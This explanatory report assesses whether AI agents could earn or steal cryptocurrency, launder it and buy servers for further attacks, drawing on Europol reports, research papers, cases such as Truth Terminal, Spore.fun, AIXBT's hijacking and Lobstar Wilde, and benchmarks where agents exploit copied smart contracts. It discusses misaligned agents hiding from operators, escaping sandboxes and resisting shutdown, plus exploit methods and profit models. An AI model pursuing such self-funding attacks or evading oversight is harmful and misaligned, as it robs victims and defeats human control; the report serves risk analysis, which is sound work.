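# AI agents that fund their own attacks and launder the proceeds through cryptocurrency

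## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account, so that it can carry out a task over many steps by itself. Cryptocurrency is digital money that people send to one another without a bank, using a shared public record. Developers have been combining the two since about 2024, and researchers and police bodies have warned that this could lead to an agent that earns or steals cryptocurrency, hides where it came from, spends it on servers and uses the servers for further attacks, with no human taking part.

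The worry is more about the loop, in which the proceeds of one attack fund the next, than about any single crime. Ordinary cybercrime depends on people, who want a share of the money and whom the police can sometimes arrest. An agent that funded its own operations would not depend on such people, and shutting down one of its servers would achieve little if it had already rented another.

### Who has made the claim

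The most official version of the claim comes from Europol, the EU's police agency. Its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025), based on intelligence from thousands of investigations, says in one sentence that fully autonomous AI could open the way to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". This is a forecast, supported only by the general trend. Europol cites no case, and the surrounding passage is about people using AI to automate phishing (messages that trick victims into giving up passwords or money) and large cyberattacks.

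A year later, Europol made a stronger claim in *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its yearly report on cybercrime. It wrote that criminals have already begun to use agents that can run whole criminal workflows "with little to no human involvement". But this claim appears in a closing chapter of examples of what the future might look like, and Europol again named no case. In the chapter on online fraud, Europol writes more cautiously that agentic AI "remains a developing driver for crime" and expects criminals to automate parts of their work with it. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but the cautious one is probably the better guide because it appears among descriptions of what investigators met in 2025.

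Marino and Juels make the fullest argument in their position paper *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025, revised 2026). They hold that access to cryptocurrency opens up kinds of harm that access to ordinary money does not. In their closest example to a full cycle of self-funded attacks and laundering, an agent raises funds through innocent cryptocurrency trading, buys computing power with them, and uses it to run a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, for cyberattacks. Elsewhere they suggest that agents might launder the takings of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Together these examples cover every part of the cycle, but Marino and Juels never work them through as one case.

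*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities, supplies the term "unstoppable autonomous agents". It defines such an agent as one that nobody can shut down, and which may also have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one on purpose, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and copy itself. The agent is unstoppable because nobody can switch off the computers it runs on, and money matters only as a means of keeping them running.

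### Cryptocurrency in outline

A blockchain is a ledger copied on every computer in a network. The computers add an entry once enough of them agree on it, and nobody can alter it afterwards without controlling most of the network. The best-known blockchains are Bitcoin and Ethereum. Coins are held at addresses, which are strings of characters that work like account numbers with no name attached. Whoever holds an address's private key, a secret number, can sign a message that moves its coins. Allen and colleagues write that to own a bitcoin simply means to be the recipient in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain. The network checks the signature the same way whether the signer is a person, a company or a program, so an AI agent can hold cryptocurrency without anyone's permission.

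Some blockchains also store programs called smart contracts, which can hold cryptocurrency and pay it out by their own rules. Usually, not even the author can change a smart contract after publishing it. A stablecoin is a token whose value tracks a currency such as the dollar. The two largest are Circle's USDC and Tether's USDT, and both companies can freeze their tokens.

Most cryptocurrency holders eventually want ordinary money, which they can get through an off-ramp, such as an exchange, a broker or a desk that swaps cryptocurrency for cash. In most countries, exchanges and banks must ask customers to prove who they are, a requirement called "know your customer" (KYC). Many cloud companies run a similar check before they rent out a server.

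Criminals commonly use mixers and bridges to keep police from tracing their money to an off-ramp. A mixer pools many users' coins so that outsiders cannot tell which payment came from whom. ChipMixer, which police took down in March 2023, may have helped to launder 152,000 bitcoins, worth about €2.73 billion by Europol's estimate. A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another. Europol calls bridges a legitimate and essential technology for connecting otherwise separate networks, but money that moves through several blockchains is harder to follow.

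Textbooks divide money laundering into three stages. Placement brings the dirty money into the financial system, for example by mixing cash into a restaurant's takings. Layering passes it through many transfers and conversions to obscure its origin. Integration returns it to the open economy as a house, a car or a business. Europol warns that real schemes are messier than this, and the model needs further adjustment for an AI agent. Cryptocurrency that an agent steals is already on a blockchain, so there is no cash to place. Integration might also be unnecessary, because an agent has no use for a house and some sellers of computing power accept cryptocurrency directly. The agent would then still have to layer the funds and answer any questions the seller asks.

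### How an agent gets a wallet and pays with it

A wallet is software that holds a private key and signs payments with it. A developer gives an agent a wallet by adding tools that the model can call to create an address, check the balance and send payments. When the model's output contains a call to the sending tool, the wallet software signs the payment and passes it to the network. Coinbase, an American exchange, offers a free kit for this. Marino and Juels list several competing kits, some of which need no programming. They add that an agent without a kit could in principle write its own tools from public code libraries.

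Control over an agent's wallet depends largely on where the key is kept. A wallet company that keeps the key can refuse to sign, while an operator who has it on their own server can take the money back. Most deployments also come with spending limits and a list of approved actions, according to *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an overview from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance. An agent "with its own wallet" therefore usually has only limited control over the money in it.

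The most widely used method for agents to pay over the web is x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) illustrates it with an agent buying a weather report. The agent requests the data, and the server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", a price such as 0.01 USDC, and the blockchain to be used for payment. The code has been part of the web's basic protocol since the 1990s but was hardly used, according to Base's *x402 payments*. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for the sum. A third party, the facilitator, checks the authorisation and submits the transfer to the blockchain, and the server sends the report.

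The buyer needs no account, session or API key (the password by which a program identifies itself), according to the documentation in Cloudflare's *x402*. Payments can also be too small for card networks to handle. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives an example from Visa's American price list, in which a flat fee of 30 cents takes nearly all of a 31-cent payment. The missing account matters most to anyone worried about criminal agents, because sellers normally ask for a name when a buyer opens one. x402 still lets the seller ask. Circle's *What is x402?* stresses that x402 is a way of negotiating a payment, not a payment system in itself. In practice the money is mostly USDC, which Circle can freeze.

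So far little money moves this way. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) counted 432,913 x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs, worth $130,171 in total, or about 30 cents each. The true total is higher, because that count covers one version of the software on one blockchain, but traffic this small would do little to hide millions of stolen dollars. No one can tell how much of it comes from agents. On the blockchain an x402 payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer of the same technical type, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats its own count as an upper bound. Operators can also generate payments to make a service look busy, and *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) concludes that measurements can at most bound the genuine demand from agents.

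### The argument from what blockchains are

Marino and Juels rest their case on four properties of blockchains, and they are candid about where each one leaks.

No authority controls a blockchain. A bank can watch a payment, hold it back or freeze the account, often because a government requires it to, but in general nobody can freeze a blockchain address or delete a smart contract. Marino and Juels call this lack of central control sovereignty. They concede that control is possible where cryptocurrency connects to the rest of the economy, through off-ramps, companies that keep their customers' keys, and stablecoins. They answer that a user can choose exchanges in countries with weak rules, stablecoins with lax checks, or a mixer. Human criminals already do all this, and there is no obvious reason why an agent could not learn to. The paper gives no evidence on whether an agent could do it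 reliably and without help.

Payments are also irreversible. An agent named Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000 instead. A bank can often reverse a mistake like that, but on a blockchain the money comes back only if the recipient returns it. Marino and Juels call this immutability and note exceptions. Ethereum has had at least one rollback, and some smart contracts contain an escape hatch for emergencies, but these are not much help to the victim of a routine theft.

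Cryptocurrency addresses are pseudonymous: they carry no names, so an investigator who finds a suspicious payment does not know who made it. But every transfer is publicly recorded, and a single transfer through an exchange that has identified its customer can reveal who is behind a whole chain of them. Marino and Juels also concede this. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell an agent's transactions from a person's, so a lack of known cases proves less than it seems to, and a strange pattern of payments is poor evidence that an AI agent made them.

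The remaining property is payment without trust. When one criminal hires another, the hired one may take the money and vanish, and neither can go to court. A smart contract can hold the fee and release it automatically when the job is done, so an agent could hire strangers who have no reason to trust it. But a smart contract has access only to what is on its blockchain, so it needs an outside service, called an oracle, to report whether something happened in the world. Allen and colleagues think a language model could do the judging for such an oracle. They point out that the model could also refuse requests that look criminal, though somebody might set up a rogue oracle without that safeguard.

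Marino and Juels derive three kinds of harm from the four properties and illustrate them with an invented case. An operator tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first harm, Autonomy, is that the scheme is hard to stop, because nobody can remove the contract and it may go on taking victims' money after the agent is gone. The second, Anonymity, is the difficulty of finding out which agent wrote the contract, without which nobody can prevent it from writing another. The third, Automaticity, is the ease of getting help. In the invented case, the agent offers a bounty for a violent crime, and whoever claims it need never learn that the employer was an AI. Marino and Juels also mention honest companies that sell computing power without knowing who is buying, which is the example that matters most for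 a self-funding agent.

Marino and Juels anticipate the objection that these are old blockchain crimes with a new culprit. They reply that agents work at scale, make mistakes and pursue intermediate goals that nobody gave them. This is only partly convincing, because an agent with a bank card would have the same traits. The blockchain makes payments hard to stop and hard to trace, but Marino and Juels concede gaps in both properties and accept that these gaps make the harms milder. Their argument is strongest for harm that stays on the blockchain, such as the pyramid scheme. It is weaker for an agent that needs servers, which has to deal with the outside economy each time it repeats the cycle.

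### Whether a wallet makes an agent independent

In their survey, Allen and colleagues call it a misconception that an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive" on its own. They separate two meanings of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, and current agents have a good deal of it. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering and shutdown, which smart contracts have and agents mostly lack. A wallet provides automation, since the agent can pay without waiting for a person to approve, but it adds to neither kind of autonomy. It doesn't make the agent more intelligent, and whoever runs the servers can still turn them off.

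A blockchain is not necessary even for automation, since banks and card companies can offer it too and have started to. Allen and colleagues do acknowledge one advantage of blockchains, which is that they treat an agent's payment no differently from a person's and make both hard to block.

Ari Juels co-wrote the position paper and co-edited the survey, so the two are unlikely to represent opposing views. In the University of Bern's announcement of the survey, Juels said that combining cryptocurrency and AI naively can be "like soldering Jell-O". The documents are broadly consistent if the danger comes from an agent's access to servers and a wallet is one way to get that access. An agent needs a language model and a machine to run on. The machine's owner can cut the agent off, and so can the company that owns the model if it sells access to it.

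An agent may be able to get around the owner of the machine it runs on. Marino and Juels describe projects that run agents on decentralised networks, inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed parts of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what happens there. With many machines available, no single owner could end the agent by shutting one down. This weakens the wallet argument, but the agent still depends on the owners being paid, and it stops if it runs out of money. It therefore relies less on any one owner's goodwill and more on a steady income.

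### A criminal's agent and a disobedient one

The same trail of payments could come from misuse or misalignment. A criminal may set an agent to work and want it to succeed, which Marino and Juels classify as misuse. An agent may also act against its operator's wishes because its training or instructions gave it aims that nobody intended. This is usually called misalignment, and it need not involve anything like malice. For example, an agent told to maximise reposts on a social network may find that abuse works best. Because money helps with almost any goal, an agent might seek it even in pursuit of a harmless one. The pyramid scheme falls somewhere between misuse and misalignment, because the operator gave a reckless order but did not ask for fraud.

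Outsiders can also hijack an agent. In 2025 a human thief slipped commands to AIxbt, an agent that owned cryptocurrency, and got it to send the thief about $100,000 worth.

A criminal operator can help whenever the agent gets stuck, by lending a name for an identity check, paying the first server bill or restarting the software after a crash. A disobedient agent has no such help, and its operator will probably switch it off if they find out what it is doing, so it has to hide from the operator as well as the police. Success by a criminal's agent is therefore weak evidence of what a disobedient one could do. Europol is mainly concerned with the criminal's agent, and expects offenders to use such systems to distance themselves from the crime. Allen and colleagues cover both kinds of agent.

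### Six steps

The full claim breaks down into six steps, and an agent has to take all of them without a human.

1. Earn: the agent gets cryptocurrency through its own actions, whether by trade, paid work, fraud or theft. Starting money from an operator does not count.
2. Hold: it keeps the coins under a private key that it can use and that nobody else can override. Many agents with wallets fail here, because the operator or a wallet company has control of the key too.
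3. Launder: it obscures the origin of the coins well enough to spend them. An agent that earned its money honestly can skip this.
4. Buy: it pays for servers, access to a model or other supplies, and gets past any identity check on the way. In tests so far this check has been a common point of failure.
5. Attack: it uses what it bought to commit a further crime, with no person choosing the target or steering.
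6. Repeat: the takings pay for another round. This requires the agent to meet a break-even condition, meaning that its expected income at least covers the cost of running it, failed attempts included.

Judging each case requires knowing which of the steps the agent took and what people still did. A case can still fit the claim if a criminal launches the agent and then does nothing more, but a criminal who returns to open the server account has taken the fourth step for the agent. It also matters whether the money was real, because a simulated theft shows skill but not that the agent could keep or spend what it stole.

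An agent that usually succeeds at each step may still usually fail to complete all six, so evidence for single steps is weaker evidence for the whole sequence. As an illustration, if an agent had an 80% chance at each step and the steps were independent, it would complete all six about 26% of the time and two full rounds about 7% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and an agent that can easily retry will do better than this. But if an exchange freezes its coins or a server company closes its account, the agent may have no means to retry.

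## AI agents that earn openly: Truth Terminal, Spore.fun and the agent-token market

The best-known AI agent with its own money is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts crude jokes and odd philosophy on the social network X. In October 2024 its wallet held cryptocurrency worth more than a million dollars, and some people called it the first AI millionaire. People did most of the work of making this money, so it is weaker evidence for the first of the six steps than if the model had earned it by itself.

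### How Truth Terminal got rich

Andy Ayrey, who created Truth Terminal, also ran a website called Infinite Backrooms, where two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus model talked to each other endlessly. The copies began to preach about an obscene picture from the early internet. Ayrey wrote a paper about this and shared it with Truth Terminal, which runs on Meta's Llama model. Truth Terminal then started posting about the picture too, according to DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge*.

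In July 2024, Truth Terminal posted that it could use some money, among other things for its own processor, and shared a Bitcoin address. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to the wallet, which Ayrey had set up. Andreessen later described the money as an unconditional research grant to both the chatbot and Ayrey.

The larger sum came from a memecoin, a token that people buy because a joke is popular. In October an anonymous person launched one called GOAT, named after the picture, and tagged Truth Terminal on X. Truth Terminal endorsed it, and strangers also sent tokens to the wallet. According to IQ.wiki, Truth Terminal's holdings included 1.93 million GOAT, worth more than $832,000 after GOAT's total market value had passed $400 million.

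Truth Terminal almost certainly did not issue GOAT itself, although *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) says it did. Ayrey said publicly that someone else had made the token, and Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) credit an anonymous developer in *Truth Terminal*.

The model did not control the money either. Ayrey posted that he managed the wallet and would hand it to a legal entity. In January 2025 he announced a foundation to look after the assets, as ChainCatcher reported in *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025). The foundation's ultimate goal was to make Truth Terminal an autonomous entity, which implies that it was not yet one.

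It is less clear how much Ayrey controlled the posts. He said he monitored them and had deleted only two, according to DL News. But Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* describes him as approving posts before they went out. In an interview with Agnew, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he said he selected among branches of the model's output. In all of these accounts, Ayrey could decide what the public saw.

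The blog amistrongeryet argued at the time that the episode revealed more about cryptocurrency culture than about AI, because people had found the chatbot funny and given it money. It also warned against taking market values literally. If someone invents 150,000,001 coins and sells one to a friend for a dollar, the remaining coins are worth $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay that for them. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI made $150 million. It matters less for Truth Terminal's own GOAT, which was only about 0.2% of the total and which Ayrey could probably have sold for a good part of the listed price.

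Truth Terminal's own posts attracted the gifts, and Ayrey told Agnew that the model had persuaded him to act on its behalf. An agent that can persuade people to act for it needs fewer abilities of its own. But Truth Terminal had a great deal of human help, and the full claim is about agents that manage without any.

### Spore.fun and its sealed keys

Spore.fun was an attempt to run agents without a human keeper. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, which rents out trusted execution environments, launched it in December 2024 as a contest in which agents had to cover their own costs or shut down.

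Each agent ran inside a sealed part of a processor and kept its private key there. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) explains that an agent in such an environment can generate its own key, which nobody can extract, not even the person who deployed the agent. This gives the agent much stronger control over its money than Truth Terminal had, because Ayrey could have emptied Truth Terminal's wallet at any time.

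A new agent first issued a token on Solana, a blockchain popular for memecoins, and advertised it on X. It used early money from the launch to pay Phala for its servers. If the token's total valuation reached $500,000, the agent could create successors, which inherited its settings with small random changes, for example to how often it posted. If the token fell short within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent deleted itself and any leftover money went into a common fund.

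Even as designed, the process needed people to buy the tokens, so Phala exaggerates when it advertises this as evolution without human intervention. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) reports that people could also vote on proposals that shaped an agent's successors.

Hu and Rong observed the experiment in the first months of 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, followed the tokens on the blockchain and interviewed two of the core developers. The agents issued tokens, paid for computing and created successors when they reached the threshold. The second generation had two successors, the third six, the fourth four and the fifth one. By 18 May 2025 all 13 had stopped running. The original agent was still active, with a token valued at $1.1 million and $114,072 in its wallet.

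Much of the trouble came from "snipers", traders and automated programs that watch for new tokens. The wallets that paid for launches were public, so snipers could see a launch coming and buy the first tokens before ordinary buyers could. Hu and Rong write that this wiped out one early generation. The developers released a patch that spread the money over seven candidate launches, and honest buyers complained. A later version launched candidates in phases and dropped any that attracted suspicious buying. Hu and Rong consider these human interventions crucial to the survival of later generations.

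Other people interfered for fun. The agents stored every reply and used the replies to write new posts, so users could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it many times. The same memory made two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve, behave differently. When a developer proposed letting the community help design their successors, Adam posted a refusal and Eve welcomed the idea. Tong then chose to write separate rules for the two family lines, so the agents' posts influenced the experiment only through a human's decision.

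The sealed key also gave only limited protection. X could suspend the agents' accounts, and it requires a verified phone number from anyone who posts through its paid developer service. The developers could not take an agent's coins, but they had a kill switch that could stop any agent and so prevent it from spending them.

Spore.fun is the strongest case so far for the buying step, but the seller was unusually friendly. Phala's team had built the experiment and wanted to host the agents, so no agent had to find a supplier or explain itself to one. Hu and Rong report the surviving agent's wallet balance but not its server costs, so it is impossible to tell how easily it covered them.

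### The market for agent tokens

Truth Terminal and Spore.fun were part of a much larger boom. By September 2025, people had launched more than 17,000 agents on Virtuals Protocol, one of the platforms for creating agents with their own tokens. Many projects presented their agent as an investor that would manage money by itself.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) examined how often this was true. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in cryptocurrency, and Zhao belongs to IC3, the research group behind Allen and colleagues' survey. They found that 1,035 of more than 1,900 projects tagged as AI fitted their definition of a trading or investment agent, and chose ten of these for closer study, mostly the largest of each type.

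Only three of the ten traded with pooled funds. Two put money into passive schemes that earn interest, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Yu and colleagues could not confirm that even those three traded without human involvement, because the blockchain does not show whether a model or a person made a trade.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of these agents do not trade autonomously. Ten hand-picked projects are too few to establish this for the whole market, and failing to verify that an agent is autonomous does not prove that it isn't. Their interviews make the conclusion more believable, because developers with good reason to praise their own products admitted these limits. Contributors to ElizaOS, the software that runs Spore.fun and many other agents, said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that few agents on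 its platform were advanced at carrying out trades.

There may be exceptions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a review of 20 agent projects, classes one called Billy Bets as fully autonomous because it places sports bets around the clock with no human involved. That classification does not depend on whether the bets win.

To see who made money, Yu and colleagues studied a partly different set of projects, 11 on Solana with public wallets, and the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens. At the height of the boom, the holders had a net gain of at least $2.4 billion on paper. By the end of February 2026, they had a net loss of $191.7 million, while the projects' own treasuries still had a net gain of $34.3 million. About 62% of the wallets had lost money. The top 1% of profitable wallets took 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion.

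The median holder lost less than $30 in every project and broke even in two. The big losses were concentrated in a few large wallets, one of which lost $96.8 million on GOAT.

The tokens' prices had little to do with how well the agents invested. The token of Axelrod, one of the three agents that traded, reached a total value of $22.7 million, although its treasury never held more than $2,244. Buyers were betting on the popularity of AI agents in general. Nearly all the agent tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other, around the turn of 2025, and then fell by 93% on average, while Solana's own coin fell by 54% from peak to trough over the study period. Yu and colleagues compare the pattern of gains to a pyramid scheme's, because early buyers did well at the expense of later ones, but they stress that they are not accusing anyone of designing it that way.

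Truth Terminal was one of only two projects whose holders were still ahead overall, by $24.1 million. Its treasury showed a loss, but it did not necessarily spend more than it received. Yu and colleagues inferred purchases from daily changes in each wallet's balance, so they counted a free token as if the wallet had bought it at that day's price. A wallet full of free tokens will therefore show a loss when those tokens fall in value.

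### Two agents that lost their money

AIXBT looks less gullible in detailed accounts of the theft than in Marino and Juels's short one. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, on 18 March 2025 an attacker got into the dashboard that AIXBT's operators use to control it and queued two prompts telling the agent to send 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,200. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH after hacker gained* reports that AIXBT's maintainer insisted the attacker had hacked the dashboard and nobody had manipulated the agent.

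If the maintainer is right, the agent followed a command that came through the proper channel, and a more sceptical model might have done the same. The weak point was a login provided for humans. An agent with no human operator wouldn't need one, but it would still have to read messages and web pages written by strangers, which might contain instructions.

The AI agent Lobstar Wilde lost its money by giving it away, not through theft. In February 2026 its developer, Nik Pash, gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency and told it to turn that into $1 million, ForkLog reported. Strangers soon made a token in its name, arranged for the trading fees to go to its wallet and gave it 5% of the supply. Then a user on X asked for a small sum, supposedly to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of the token.

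There are two explanations for the transfer. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* describes an error of scale, with the agent sending about 52.4 million tokens instead of 52,439. Edge & Node's *the 450000 lesson no one asked for* cites a published post-mortem that ruled out a deliberate injection of commands and attributed the transfer to a crash that forced the agent to start afresh. Both could be true, since an agent that had lost track of its holdings might well get an amount wrong.

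The size of the loss is also uncertain. ForkLog and Finance Magnates put it at about $250,000, while Marino and Juels give $450,000. The recipient reportedly sold the tokens for only about $40,000 because there were not enough buyers at the listed price. The token's price then rose by more than 30% as the story spread. Edge & Node raise the possibility that the incident was a marketing stunt.

Neither case suggests that agents can't hold money. A limit on payment size would probably have prevented most of the loss in each case. But an operator usually sets such limits, and an agent acting alone would have to set its own and keep it even when someone gave it a persuasive reason to lift it.

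### Earning by work or by trading

An agent could earn money without fame by doing ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from 2025, tested this on real freelance projects such as 3D animation, game development and architectural design. A project counted as a success only if the agent completed all of it to a professional standard. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a success rate of 2.5% for Manus, then among the best agents. Models have improved enormously since, so this figure is not a limit on what agents can do in late 2026.

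Qu and colleagues also describe an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Whether it made a profit depends on what the posts cost to produce. One model they cite as an example costs about a dollar an hour to run, so a full week would cost $168 and leave $32 for all other expenses. Running costs are falling fast, however, and even a small surplus meets the break-even condition.

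They rightly complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what an agent earns and what it spends. An agent may finish a job and still lose money on it if it needs many attempts. It also has to collect the fee. Qu and colleagues describe payments going directly into the agent's wallet, but acknowledge that an agent has no legal identity and would struggle to use a bank. Without a person's account, it would therefore have difficulty serving clients who pay in ordinary money.

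An agent that trades does not need clients and can work entirely in cryptocurrency. Yu and colleagues summarise several tests of trading agents, with mostly discouraging results. In one, most agents failed to beat a strategy of buying a selection of large American stocks and holding them for four months. In another, which included cryptocurrency, general intelligence did not make a model a good trader. In a third, the agent's design, including its tools and memory, affected profits more than the choice of model. One result was more encouraging, as a team of agents managing a portfolio of the 30 largest cryptocurrencies did better than single agents, although this does not compare the team with the market.

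These tests also date from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. Still, there is reason to expect agents to improve more slowly at trading than at freelance work. A client will pay for a finished animation even if ten other agents could have made it, but a trader profits only by knowing something the price does not already reflect. That is hard for an agent whose model anyone else can rent. If the agent's wallet is known, rivals can also watch its trades and buy or sell ahead of it, much as the snipers did with Spore.fun.

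### Why fame is a poor income for a criminal

Apart from the $200 for blog posts, nearly all the income in these cases came from publicity. People sent tokens to Truth Terminal because it amused them, bought Spore.fun's tokens because self-replicating agents were exciting, and gave Lobstar Wilde a share of a coin they had named after it. Pash's $50,000 was starting money from a developer, so it does not count as earnings.

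Income from publicity can still pay an agent's running costs. At a dollar an hour, the $114,072 in the wallet of Spore.fun's survivor would last about 13 years, provided that the agent could sell its holdings at the listed price. The agent did not earn this money through skill, but a server company would accept it anyway. The source of the income affects whether an agent can keep itself running only if the income is likely to stop. Here it probably is, because the tokens depended on novelty and the 13 successors on Spore.fun did not survive even with developers helping them.

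Besides earning, the cases include one fairly convincing example of holding, Spore.fun's sealed keys, and one of buying, from Phala. They include no attacks, and no laundering because the agents had nothing to hide. That openness also makes them a poor model for a self-funding criminal agent. Truth Terminal and Lobstar Wilde received gifts because their wallets were public and thousands of people were watching. An agent hiding from the police, or from its own operator, could not invite that attention, at least not under its own name. It would have to earn quietly, and theft is the most direct way to do that in cryptocurrency.

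## Tests of AI agents that steal from smart contracts

Researchers have measured theft more closely than any other part of the claim. Since 2025, several groups have set AI agents to attack copies of real smart contracts and counted the money the agents would have taken. The agents have improved very quickly. It is much less clear that an agent could cover its costs with the money it stole, because most of the tests start from a contract that the testers already know is vulnerable, and finding one accounts for much of a thief's costs.

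### Why smart contracts suit such tests

A flaw in a smart contract is easier to price than most software flaws because it is worth roughly what somebody can withdraw through it. A flaw in a web browser, by contrast, might be worth nothing or millions, depending on who exploits it and against whom. This is why Xiao, Killian and colleagues chose smart contracts for SCONE-bench, a test they built with Anthropic in 2025. They give the example of Balancer, a trading application that lost more than $120 million in November 2025 because of an error in how its code rounded numbers.

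The code is also public, though not always in a readable form. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 past hacks for *CyberChainBench* and found published source code for 79% of the contracts. For the others, an agent has to work from the machine code.

Testers can also attack a contract without harming anyone by copying the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment, usually just before a real hack, and running the copy on their own computer. The copied contracts hold the same balances and follow the same rules as the originals, so an attack that succeeds on the copy would have succeeded on the real blockchain at that moment if nobody else had interfered.

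Flaws that allow price manipulation are common, and led to 23% of the hacks in Huang and colleagues' collection. Many contracts lend cryptocurrency against collateral, and some calculate the collateral's value from the current price in a pool where people trade tokens. A very large trade can briefly distort that price, and a contract that uses it may then lend much more than the collateral is worth. The attacker doesn't need much money, because some contracts offer flash loans, which require no collateral as long as the borrower repays within the same transaction. Other flaws are simpler. For example, a developer may have forgotten to restrict who can use a sensitive function.

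### SCONE-bench and two new flaws

SCONE-bench consists of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent got a contract's source code and some data about it, an hour to work, and a starting balance of a million of the blockchain's own coins. It succeeded if it finished with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with. Ten models, with eight tries each, together exploited 207 of the contracts and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

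Many of these hacks happened before the models were trained, so the models may have learned about them from news reports and technical write-ups. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts hacked after March 2025, or after June for the newest model, Claude Opus 4.5. The three strongest models exploited 19 of these 34 contracts (56%), for up to $4.6 million. A year earlier, the best agents had exploited 2% of them, for about $5,000.

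Xiao and colleagues calculated that the amount stolen had doubled every 1.3 months, but two hacks account for 92% of the $4.6 million, so this rate depends on very few cases. Part of the growth came from agents taking more money through the same flaw rather than finding more flaws. On one token, GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million through the same flaw because it also emptied the other pools that the flaw affected.

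The more relevant experiment for a self-funding agent was a search for flaws that nobody had reported. Xiao and colleagues picked 2,849 recent contracts from the 9.4 million published on one blockchain over six months, keeping only tokens with readable code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available in trading pools. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. In one contract, a function that should only have shown users an estimate of their rewards also changed their balances. The other contract did not check who was entitled to collect certain fees.

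One pass over all 2,849 contracts with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The two flaws it found were worth $3,694, which leaves a surplus of $218, or $109 per flaw, before transaction fees, servers and the researchers' work. The first flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the total, so the agent would have lost money if a rival had exploited either flaw first.

An attacking agent could easily have lost both opportunities to someone else. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging a rescue of the money exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous well-meaning hacker recovered it and returned it to the owners. Four days after the agents found the second flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. But the first flaw would have yielded almost $19,000 in June, when the trading pools held more money, so an agent that searched a few months earlier would have made a good profit.

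Xiao and colleagues expected the search to become cheaper. An attacker could exclude more unpromising contracts beforehand, and the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models.

### A1 and the expected profit of a scan

A few months before SCONE-bench, *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) presented an agent called A1 and a model of when running such an agent would be profitable. A1 starts with a contract's address and a point in the blockchain's history, and it has six tools. Four collect information: the source code, the contract's original settings, its current state, and a version of the code without comments and unused parts. The fifth runs a proposed attack on a copy of the blockchain, and the sixth converts the attack's gains into the blockchain's own coin.

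The language model gets five attempts to write an attack as a program. A1 runs each program and returns the result to the model, including whether the attack made money and where it failed. A1 reports only attacks that made a profit on the copy, which avoids the false alarms that are common when a language model only reads code and lists possible flaws.

Gervais and Zhou tried A1 with six models on 36 past hacks, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. The simulated takings were $9.33 million, including $8.59 million from a single hack. The best model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54.2% of its runs. The full A1 system is not public, so *V2E* (2026), a paper on a competing tool, rebuilt it from the published description. The rebuilt version succeeded on 22 of the same 36 hacks, reasonably close to the original 26.

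Gervais and Zhou give the expected profit from scanning one contract as:

expected profit = ρ × P × S × R − C

Here ρ is the share of contracts that have an exploitable flaw, P is the chance that the agent finishes before someone else exploits the flaw, S is the chance that it writes a working attack, R is the revenue from the attack, and C is the cost of a scan. Gervais and Zhou cap R at $20,000 so that a few huge hacks do not dominate the result. For o3-pro, C is about $6, half for the model and half for other computing.

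If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw and the agent starts scanning as soon as the flaw appears, P and S together are 46.5%. With takings of $20,000, the expected income per scan is 0.001 × 0.465 × $20,000 = $9.30, which leaves an expected profit of $3.30 after the $6 cost of the scan. If the agent starts a week late, P and S together fall to 21%, because other attackers have often exploited the flaw first. The expected income is then $4.20, and the agent loses an average of $1.80 per scan.

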